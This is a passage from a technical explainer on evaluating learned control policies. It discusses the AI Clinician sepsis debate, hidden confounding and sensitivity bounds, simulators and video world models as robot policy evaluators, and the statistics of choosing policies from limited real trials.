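Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid this by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and splits the other 1% evenly among the remaining 24 actions. This gives every patient some weight, but each of those 24 actions has a probability of only about 0.0004, so one disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement on an equally common action would. Patients whose treatment matched the recommendations at every step can therefore still dominate the estimate.

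Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this estimate uses only patients who received neither drug, and that these patients were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit from the same effect because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

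That reply explains the strange result, but it also implies that the estimator can rate an absurd policy above the doctors because healthier patients matched it. The estimate for a policy that recommends more vasopressor could still be biased in a similar way. A more direct answer would compare the patients who have most of the weight in the estimate with the rest, for example by initial severity and length of stay.

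Jeter and colleagues also overstated part of their case. They claimed that, under importance sampling, a policy can avoid being penalized for deaths by disagreeing with doctors in difficult cases. Komorowski and colleagues replied that little can be learned from a disagreement, whichever side was right. With enough data and a complete record of each patient's health, the weights on similar patients whose treatment matched the policy would make up for the patients left out. But so few patients match, and the state omits so much of what doctors see, that neither requirement is likely to be met.

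### Lower mortality where doctors agreed with the policy

The 2018 paper's second piece of evidence seems easier to understand. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as the gap widened in either direction, so a graph of mortality against the gap is U-shaped.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own policy, a policy that picked doses at random, and a policy that never treated anyone. All three had the U shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

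The shape appears because doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often. For the policy that never treats, the gap is the dose the patient received. The other curves look similar because most doses are small compared with the largest ones. The analysts divided non-zero doses into quartiles, so three of the four levels are close to zero on the graph's scale, and most recommendations barely change a patient's position on it.

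Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their original graph averages the gap between given and recommended doses over a patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match. They published a new version based on the total absolute gap. This stops the differences from cancelling out, but it doesn't account for sicker patients tending to receive larger doses.

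### Unusual advice, and its dependence on the coding

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records link aggressive treatment to poor outcomes. The records contain almost no untreated patients in the same condition, so training can overestimate the benefit of minimal treatment, as it can with other untested actions, and following the resulting recommendation could kill a patient.

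The AI Clinician's developers limited this risk by excluding rare transitions. Still, in 237 of the 750 states, 5% or fewer of the recorded decisions matched the recommended one.

Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the method and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence about the original policy because it concerns a single patient, and because their version used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that this patient's doctors had tolerated the low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the dose, which suggests that something outside the record explained their decision.

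Their objection to four-hour steps is stronger. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to the drug and recover within a single step. The summary of that step may then show a normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and a policy could learn from such summaries to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data. The 2018 paper also notes that the records list laboratory results under the time the sample was taken, so the policy could use some results before the doctors had them.

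The learned policy also depends heavily on how patients are grouped into states. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters, trained a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. The advice a doctor received from such a system would depend mostly on the random starting point.

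The AI Clinician study kept the learned policy fixed and used 500 different clusterings to estimate the clinicians' behaviour. The lower bound on the policy's estimated value exceeded the upper bound on the clinicians' in 66.4% of the clusterings. In the other third or so, the policy's estimated value was not clearly higher.

Komorowski and colleagues simulated the doctors' policy in their model and report a mortality of 22.47%, almost the same as the 22.5% in the data. They offer this as evidence that the model fits. But they had built the model from the doctors' decisions, so the match shows that it reproduces what happened under those decisions and is little evidence of what would happen under different ones.

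### A helpful drug that looks harmful

All these estimates also assume that the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 severe cases and 1,000 mild ones, and a drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
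|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among treated | 320 | 10 | 330 (33%) |
| Untreated | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among untreated | 100 | 80 | 180 (18%) |

Giving the drug to everyone would lower mortality from 30% to 22.5%, but if the record omits severity, the drug appears to almost double the risk of death.

Importance sampling gets the right answer only if it knows the severity. To estimate deaths when everyone receives the drug, it divides each treated death by the chance that such a patient received it:

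$$\frac{320/0.8 + 10/0.2}{2000} = 22.5\%$$

An analyst without severity data sees only that half of all patients received the drug, and computes $(330/0.5)/2000 = 33\%$. A Q-function would make the same mistake, because it would also average severe and mild patients together.

More records of the same kind do not correct the estimates. With two million patients, they would still be 33% and 18%, only with narrower confidence intervals. A second hospital could give the drug to half its patients at random and have the same death rates because the drug really does raise deaths from 18% to 33%. If the records contain only treatments and deaths, no calculation could distinguish the two hospitals. To tell them apart, the analyst would need a measure of severity, or some patients whose treatment didn't depend on severity.

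Intensive-care records contain many signs of severity, so the real bias should be smaller than in this example. But as Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), doctors also rely on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, which the record often omits. Clustering can hide even recorded variables by putting patients of different severity into the same state.

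*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag learned a sepsis policy from simulated records, so they could measure its true performance by running it in the simulator. Weighted importance sampling and a learned model both gave optimistic estimates, but the policy performed poorly in the simulator.

Repeated decisions make confounding worse. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect. Half the patients will recover, and doctors can partly tell which. At each step, they treat a patient who will recover with probability 0.59 and one who won't with probability 0.41. After ten steps, a patient treated every time is about 32 times as likely to be one who will recover as one who won't. Off-policy evaluation therefore estimates a recovery rate of 97% for always treating and 3% for never treating, although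 the true rate is 50% for both.

### How much confounding would change the conclusion?

Sensitivity analysis can show how strong hidden confounding would have to be to overturn a result, though it cannot remove this bias. Namkoong and colleagues measure that strength by $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which the odds of receiving a treatment may differ between two patients who look the same in the record. If $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding. In the drug example, the odds are $0.8/0.2 = 4$ for severe cases and $0.2/0.8 = 1/4$ for mild ones, so $\Gamma$ is 16.

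For each $\Gamma$, the analyst computes the best and worst values a policy could have. In the drug example, the analyst doesn't know how many untreated patients would have died with the drug, or how many treated patients would have died without it. $\Gamma$ limits how far the odds of death in these unobserved cases can differ from the odds in the observed ones. The drug looks harmful in every case this limit allows until $\Gamma$ reaches about 2.2. Beyond that, the data are compatible with a helpful drug. An intensive-care doctor who knows that severity strongly influences treatment would consider 2.2 far too low to trust the result.

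Namkoong and colleagues applied a more general method to Oberst and Sontag's simulator. They compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and let hidden conditions affect only that first decision, with a true $\Gamma$ of 5. Their bounds correctly showed that the antibiotics policy was better for $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, a range that includes the true value. A simpler bound showed this only up to 1.75.

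The method depends on the assumption that hidden information affects only one decision. If it affects every decision, a simple bound has to allow a factor of $\Gamma$ at each step. Even with $\Gamma = 1.1$, these factors multiply to 3.8 over 14 steps, so if the estimated mortality is 10%, the true mortality could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors throughout a patient's stay, partly based on what they see at the bedside, so a similar analysis of the AI Clinician would probably be inconclusive. Analysts would also have to choose a plausible $\Gamma$, which can't be estimated from the records.

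### Choosing among several sepsis policies

In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) studied the narrower problem of which estimator best ranks candidate treatment policies. They also used a version of Oberst and Sontag's simulator, with eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. They trained 96 policies with different network sizes, learning rates and numbers of training rounds, and compared the estimated rankings with the true one.

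Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) consistently gave the best rankings of the policies among the methods tested, which included weighted importance sampling, a learned model and weighted doubly robust estimation. It also needed far more computation. Importance sampling needs one network to estimate the doctors' behaviour and can reuse it for every candidate policy. FQE fits a new network in every round for every candidate, so 96 policies and 20 rounds require 1,920 fits. The rounds for one policy must run one after another, although different policies can run in parallel.

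Tang and Wiens therefore propose two stages. An estimator that needs little computation, such as weighted importance sampling, ranks all the candidates, and FQE then chooses among the most promising ones. If 24 of the 96 reach the second stage, the number of FQE fits falls to 480. However, the first stage may discard a good policy, which FQE can't then recover. Users of the method also have to choose in advance how many candidates to keep.

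In their main experiments, Tang and Wiens tested the estimators on much easier data than a hospital would provide. The simulated doctors chose treatments uniformly at random, so the 10,000 episodes in each dataset covered the possible actions well, and no hidden variables influenced the choices. When Nie and colleagues hid some variables in their sepsis simulation, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) usually selected much worse policies than weighted importance sampling did. FQE is a sensible choice when the record is nearly complete, but Tang and Wiens's result does not show that it would pick the best policy using real intensive-care data.

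### Has a learned sepsis policy helped patients?

Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, called for prospective evaluation in clinical trials in their 2018 paper, and wrote a few months later that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly. They answered many of the objections by saying that they had published a proof of concept. That is fair, but a proof of concept also needs a trustworthy estimate of the policy's value, and the small effective sample and possible confounding undermine theirs.

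Several later studies have examined how doctors respond to such advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied clinicians' responses to recommendations based on the AI Clinician. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to test how the system's suggestions affect prescribing. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined less direct effects on doctors' choices in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Such studies are necessary because doctors who follow only some of the recommendations are carrying out a different policy from the one the analysts evaluated, though a change in prescribing does not by itself show that survival has improved.

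The OVISS study, published in JAMA in 2025, examined only when to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who are already receiving another vasopressor. The researchers learned a rule from hospital records and tested it on records from other hospitals. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment had agreed with the rule died less often. A single decision is easier to evaluate than a whole course of treatment, and using records from several hospitals guards against a rule that works in only one. However, doctors chose who received vasopressin and when, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain some or all of the lower death rate.

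Neither the AI Clinician study nor OVISS randomly assigned patients to treatment with or without the learned policy, so their results do not show that a learned sepsis policy improves patients' outcomes. Larger sets of similar records would not show whether one does.

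## Can a simulator stand in for the real system?

A hospital cannot repeat a patient's stay with different doses. The owner of a cooling plant or a robot can approximate such a repeat by running a new policy in a simulator, a program that computes how the system would respond to each action. A simulated day costs almost nothing and harms nobody. Whether the result carries over to the real system depends on the information the simulator is based on and how well someone has checked it.

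### Built by hand or learned from the log

An engineer builds a simulator from physics and documents such as the chiller manufacturer's performance curves. Those curves cover a water temperature of 44°F even if the operator never used it, so the simulator can give different predictions for two buildings whose logs are identical but whose chillers differ. A model fitted to the log, like the model-based estimators described earlier, can only extrapolate to 44°F from the settings in the log.

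Hand-built simulators have their own errors, such as a friction coefficient that someone looked up instead of measuring, but these errors do not come from gaps in the log. Agreement between a hand-built simulator and an estimate from the log is therefore better evidence than agreement between two estimates from the same log.

Many researchers now test robots with video world models, which predict the next camera images from the current images and the robot's action. Developers usually start with a model trained on general video and train it further on recordings of robots. The general video adds knowledge that the recordings lack, but the model still depends on the recordings to learn what a particular gripper does to a particular cup.

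### How prediction errors build up

In the earlier example of a learned model that drifted by 14°F in a day, each step simply added its own error to those it inherited. Real systems can also shrink or amplify the inherited error. Suppose one prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$, and the system can multiply an existing error by at most $L$ per step. After $H$ steps, the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

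which is the growth rate that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives. With $\epsilon = 0.05$°F and 100 steps, the limit is about 0.5°F for $L = 0.9$, 5°F for $L = 1$ and 130°F for $L = 1.05$. The same one-step accuracy can therefore be ample for one system and useless for another. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that the system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of the error more than any other factor they studied.

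Contact between objects is especially difficult to simulate, because a gripper that closes a few millimetres too far left misses the cup. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies, such as using a group of models to estimate uncertainty, but concludes that none eliminates the problem.

The policy also reacts to the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated rooms are 1°F too warm, the policy cools them harder, so the simulated energy use is wrong too.

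### Why the training model should not also be the test

Suppose a model fitted to the log wrongly predicts that 44°F halves the plant's energy use. A controller trained in that model will choose 44°F, and a test in the same model will show the same false saving. Training tends to steer controllers toward such errors, just as it steers them toward actions with overestimated Q-values. According to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a robot policy could exploit false contacts or loopholes in the reward.

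Policies can also exploit flaws in hand-built simulators. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which navigation policies did this. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) therefore trains policies in a learned model, measures them in a different simulator, and separately tests their transfer to a physical robot. A second model fitted to the same log would be a poor substitute for that simulator, because it would probably share the first model's gaps.

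### Comparing simulated and real results

To validate a simulator as an evaluator, researchers run several policies both in it and in reality, then compare the success rates. Pearson's correlation $r$ measures how close the two sets of rates are to a straight line. Li and colleagues added the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which measures how much the simulator's ranking mistakes matter. With $R_i$ for the real success rate of policy $i$ among $n$ policies,

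$$\text{MMRV} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i - R_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]$$

Here are two invented simulators, each of which swaps one pair of neighbouring policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 35% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 55% | 35% | 30% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 10% |
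| **Pearson's r** | | **0.98** | **0.75** |
| **Spearman's rank correlation** | | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| **MMRV** | | **0.025** | **0.10** |

Simulator 1 ranks B and C in the wrong order, but their real success rates differ by only 5 points. Simulator 2 does the same with A and B, which differ by 20. MMRV accounts for the size of these gaps, but the rank correlation does not. Simulator 1 has an $r$ of 0.98 even though its success rates are 22.5 points too low on average, so a high correlation does not mean the absolute rates are right.

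A correct ranking is also stronger evidence for a simulator when it covers more policies. Ranking three policies at random gives the right order one time in six, but ranking eight does so only one time in 40,320. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator with reality on one task and three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both, which is weak evidence that the simulator would match reality on other tasks.

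### Matched simulation for robot arms

SIMPLER, the hand-built simulator that Li and colleagues presented in 2024, was designed to be just realistic enough to show which policies are better. They worked on two differences from reality:

- **Movement.** They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed its recorded path.
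- **Appearance.** They placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real textures and colours onto the objects and the arm.

Six policy checkpoints then performed three kinds of task with one type of robot. On average, $r$ was 0.924 and MMRV was 0.056. Ranking the same checkpoints by their action error on validation episodes gave an $r$ of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375, which fits Cowling's results on a real arm. The simulator's absolute success rates were less accurate. On the drawer tasks, they still differed from the real rates by about 14 points for the three policies the team examined.

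The team also tested whether one of the simulator's results held on the real arm. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the corrected versions. Another policy was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

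These results apply mostly to rigid objects and fixed cameras, and people still had to assemble the scenes. A later system, *PolaRiS* (2025), reduces that work by building the simulated scene from scans of the real one, with the same aim of preserving the ranking and relative performance of policies.

### Video world models as evaluators

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras would show after a sequence of movements (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). They tested eight checkpoints of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in generated video and on a real two-armed robot, and people scored the results. The simulator ranked the checkpoints accurately. Its success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated strongly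 with them.

The team then used an image editor to change the scenes and built real scenes to match. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that an unfamiliar object to handle would reduce success the most, a new background less, and distracting toys the least. The correlation with real success was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, but the comparison covered only four kinds of change.

Reported agreement is even closer for two later systems. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) generated 4,186 videos of eight policies and compared the policies' scores with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real robot tests. A vision-language model gave each video 0 to 5 points for progress, so the scores rank policies but do not estimate success rates. The correlation with RoboArena rose as the number of trials increased.

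*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 matched sessions each, but its world model was given each policy's sequence of actions and only had to predict their results. In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses each action after seeing the generated images, so mistakes in those images can cause it to choose the wrong actions.

The developers of these systems ran the tests themselves. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared seven world models side by side and found much worse results. Its main experiment used five policies and 20 two-armed tasks, with a conventional simulator as the reference in place of the real system. The best world model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.597 with the reference, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Rerunning the reference simulator gave a correlation of 0.942, so random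 variation between its runs explains little of the shortfall.

| Test | Policies | Real trials | Agreement | What was recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (hand-built) | 6 | About 1,500 paired episodes in the whole study | r = 0.924, MMRV = 0.056 | Ranking |
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 | Over 1,600 in the whole study | Accurate ranking, strong correlation | Ranking; absolute rates too low |
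| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Existing leaderboard | r = 0.989, Spearman = 0.970 | Ranking |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 540 | r = 0.983, MMRV = 0.002 | Ranking and linear trend, given the actions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | None in the main experiment (5,000 reference runs in a simulator) | r from −0.31 to 0.60 across seven models | Neither, reliably |

The tests also differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues computed correlations within each task and then averaged them, whereas a leaderboard combines many tasks, so errors on individual tasks can cancel. Three of their five policies were versions of one model trained on different amounts of data, which may have made them harder to tell apart. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement depends on the policies tested, and that a simulator tuned on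 familiar checkpoints may misrank one that visits new states, a risk engineers face when they test a new controller.

### Where the generated failures go wrong

World models often show failures as successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested an existing model, Ctrl-World, against a conventional simulator. Of the 109 episodes that Ctrl-World showed as successes, 26 were really failures. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks look easier than they were on the real robot, though each policy had only five real runs per task. Veo erred in the opposite direction, so evaluators cannot apply one standard correction to every model.

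Learned simulators probably overestimate success partly because their training data contains too few failures. A model trained on few missed grasps has little basis for predicting what happens after one. *ProWorld* (2026) added failed interactions from a physics simulator to the training data, which reduced the overestimates. It reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success across three policies and four tasks.

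*MiraBench* (2026) found that a model can produce plausible video and still show success after actions that should fail. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 324,000 short generated segments, chained into full episodes, and concluded that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than short-term visual realism.

Zhang and colleagues also examined small scene changes that made a policy much less reliable. The world models understated the effect in 95% of 420 comparisons. In one example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0% in the reference simulator. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

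### Staging dangerous situations

A simulator can create situations that nobody would set up in reality. The engineer can simulate a chiller failure on the hottest day of the year and see what each controller does, without exposing tenants to the heat.

Choromanski and colleagues used their video simulator to generate scenes that each contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. They kept the scenes where the robot would need both the image and the instruction to act safely. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with a pair of scissors still lying on it. The team then staged these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

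Finding a failure is useful even if the simulator is unreliable, because a small, careful experiment can confirm it. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the policy works, especially if the simulator tends to turn failures into successes. The engineer can simulate only the problems she thinks of. If she thinks of a failed chiller but not a slowly drifting sensor, she won't learn how the controller responds to the drift, however many days she simulates. Video models can also invent events, as Veo did when an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

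Comparing the simulator with the real system does not help much with failures that occur less than once in 1,000 episodes, because a few hundred paired trials will usually include no such failures.

### How many real trials are enough?

The number of real trials needed to validate a simulator depends on the claim being tested. Confirming that a simulator has correctly ranked two policies takes enough real trials to detect the difference between them. If their success rates are near 50% and truly differ by 10 percentage points, it takes about 190 real trials of each policy to estimate that difference with a 95% margin of error of 10 points. With five trials of each, the margin would be about 60 points.

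To estimate one policy's success rate, real trials can correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run $n$ situations both in reality and in simulation, and $N$ more in simulation only. With $Y$ for a real score and $f$ for a simulated one, the simpler version of their estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

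Suppose a policy succeeds in 75% of 60 real trials, 60% of the matching simulated trials, and 62% of 700 further simulations. The estimated real success rate is $62 + (75 - 60) = 77\%$. Adding the 15-point difference removes the simulator's average error, however large, provided that all the situations are random draws from the same distribution. The team's experiments met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate library.

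With many simulations, the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the differences between real and simulated scores, $Y_i - f_i$. If both scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, each difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Below that, the owner would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulator and averaging the real trials. Here $\rho$ is the correlation across situations for a single policy, which can be low even when real and simulated scores correlate highly across policies.

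Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that picked up toy objects, using 60 paired evaluations. For one policy, $\rho$ was 0.72, and adding simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by just over 25%. For another policy, $\pi_0$, $\rho$ was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. Sixty real trials combined with simulation gave about the same precision as 75 to 80 real trials alone.

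When the team left out one of $\pi_0$'s four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. That position was the hard one in both simulation and reality, and without it the simulator could not predict which of the remaining trials would go well. An engineer should therefore measure this correlation on her own policy and situations before running thousands of simulations.

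## How should the first real trials be run?

A simulator can shorten the list of candidates, but someone still has to try the new policy in the real system. Suppose the engineer runs her controller for ten days and the rooms stay comfortable on all ten. A controller with a 10% chance of failing each day would still have a 35% chance of producing that result.

### What a few trials can show

If a policy fails in a share $p$ of trials, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, we can rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is given by

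$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or more than eight years if each trial lasts a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. The policy also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails once in 2,000 trials on average would complete 3,000 without a failure only 22% of the time.

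Zhan and colleagues ran their data-centre controller in production for about 2,000 hours and reported energy savings of 14% to 21% with no violations of the safety constraints. Even if the hours were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 violations per 1,000 hours, or about 13 a year. Neighbouring hours resemble each other, so the actual upper limit is higher.

Comparing two policies also takes more trials than people tend to expect. To detect a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

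$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. Telling 75% from 70% takes about 1,250 trials of each policy, while telling 75% from 50% takes about 55. A short trial can therefore expose a bad policy, but it can't confirm a small improvement. Running both policies from the same starting situations helps. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, about 625 matched pairs are enough to tell 75% from 70%.

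Picking the best policy from a few trials exaggerates its performance, just as picking the highest offline estimate does. If eight policies all succeed 70% of the time and each gets ten trials, the best observed success rate will average about 89%. The engineer should test the chosen policy on new trials before quoting its success rate.

### The trials behind published scores

Researchers who tune in a simulator often publish the best result from many trials without reporting how many they ran. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) examines how the rankings change when a user can try only a few policies. It calls the number of policies tried the *online evaluation budget*, $B$. If $F(v)$ is the share of trained policies with a value of at most $v$, then the best of $B$ randomly drawn policies has a value of at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^B$,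 which determines the expected best value. For the five controllers in the ranking example, with true savings of 12, 10, 7, 3 and −5, the expected best value is 5.4 with one draw, 8.7 with two and 10.0 with three.

The table applies this to Qin and colleagues' published results for the simulated robot Hopper. The BREMEN algorithm trains its policy in a learned model.

| Algorithm | One policy tried | Three tried | Eight tried | All settings tried |
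|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 (3 settings) |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 (30 settings) |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 (12 settings) |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 (12 settings) |

A paper that reported only the last column would show CQL 30% ahead of cloning, but a user who can try three policies does slightly better with cloning. The ranking of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between three and eight policies. Some of the gap in the last column comes from uneven tuning, since CQL had ten times as many settings to choose from. But cloning remained competitive at small budgets when Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave cloning, CQL and TD3+BC the same number of settings on simulators of energy management, stock trading and industrial control.

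The paper's calculation assumes that the user picks policies at random and then learns each one's true value. A good offline estimate would improve on random picking, although in the paper's tests random picking sometimes did about as well as offline selection methods when the budget was small. The assumption that the user learns each policy's true value is harder to defend, because one episode gives only a noisy estimate of it.

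Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, dropped that second assumption. They also complain that papers mix up four different settings:

- **Zero-shot.** Train one policy, deploy it and leave it alone.
- **Selection before deployment.** Train several policies, test them for a fixed number of episodes, and deploy the best.
- **Selection after deployment.** Deploy one of several policies, then switch between them according to their results.
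- **Offline-to-online.** Deploy one policy and continue training it on the new data.

Many papers describe their work as if it were zero-shot, even though the policies were selected by testing them. A building owner who gets one attempt should expect worse performance than these papers report.

To measure how much less, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies per algorithm and dataset, with settings drawn at random from a range that stayed the same for every dataset. They recorded many episodes of each policy and then simulated a user with a limited budget. The simulated user receives eight of the 20 policies and sees one episode's return per trial. A *bandit* algorithm, which balances trying uncertain options against repeating good ones, decides what to run next. The kind they used picks the policy with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), commonly written as

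$$\bar G_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar G_i$ is the average return of policy $i$ so far, $n_i$ is its number of trials, $t$ is the total number of trials and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for policies with few trials. After each trial, the researchers looked up the true average return of the policy that currently seemed best. They repeated the whole simulation 500 times.

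No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, ranked first at one or more budgets on five of them, and IQL did so on four. Outside the simulated walking and running tasks, three algorithms that train in a learned model never ranked above sixth out of ten and never beat cloning. They did better on the walking and running tasks, and their developers had originally tested them only on tasks of that kind.

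### Distractor policies

On some datasets, running more trials led to worse choices of policy before it led to better ones. Jackson and colleagues traced this to what they call *distractor policies*. Among the ReBRAC policies for Hopper, one group had a mediocre average return but a higher maximum than consistently better policies, so a single lucky episode could make one of them look best.

Suppose four steady controllers always score 80, and four erratic ones score 100 with probability 0.4 and 40 otherwise, for an average of 64. If an engineer tries one controller at random and chooses it, she has a 50% chance of choosing an erratic one. If she tries all eight once, the probability that at least one erratic controller scores 100 is $1 - 0.6^4 = 87\%$, in which case she chooses one that did. The seven extra trials lower the expected score of her choice from 72 to about 66. With ten trials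 of each controller, the chance that an erratic one has the highest average score falls to about 20%, and with thirty it is well under 1%.

The team running the trials should decide in advance on a minimum number of trials for every serious candidate policy, and not stop at the first spectacular result. They should also examine the worst episodes separately, because in a building or a hospital they may matter more than the average.

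### Combining offline estimates with trials

The offline estimates are still useful once trials begin. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) treats each estimate as a noisy observation of a policy's value, combines it with the results of real trials, and uses Bayesian optimisation to decide which policy to run next.

If an offline estimate $\hat V$ has an error with standard deviation $s$, and a trial result $y$ has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the combined estimate for that policy is

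$$\hat V_{\text{new}} = \frac{\hat V/s^2 + y/\sigma^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$$

The five controllers, A to E, have offline estimates of 15, 18, 14, 8 and 20. With $s = 10$ and $\sigma = 5$, a trial counts four times as much as an offline estimate. The engineer always tries the controller with the highest current estimate. She starts with E, measures a saving of −4, and lowers its estimate from 20 to 0.8. She then tries B, measures 9 and lowers its estimate to 10.8. Next she tries A, measures 13 and lowers its estimate to 13.4. C's untested estimate of 14 is slightly higher, so she tries it, measures 6 and lowers its estimate to 7.6. After four trials she keeps A, which is in fact the best. A more cautious rule would also give D a trial, because its low estimate is uncertain too.

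She can also use trials to learn about policies she hasn't run. Suppose a sixth controller closely resembles E and has an offline estimate of 17, and the errors in the two offline estimates have a correlation of 0.8. E's result was 24 below its estimate, so the same statistical model lowers the sixth controller's estimate to 1.6, and she need not waste a trial on it. *Active Offline Policy Selection* credits this use of similarity between policies for improvements over offline selection after only a few trials. Using similarity matters most when there are more candidates than trials.

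The method depends on a realistic value for $s$, which can't be obtained from the log. If she had assumed the offline estimates were accurate to within 2 points instead of 10, E's bad trial would have lowered its estimate only to 16.7, still ahead of A and C.

### Whether to spend trials on more training

Trials also produce new training data, so an owner with a fixed number of trials can use them to choose between policies or to improve one.

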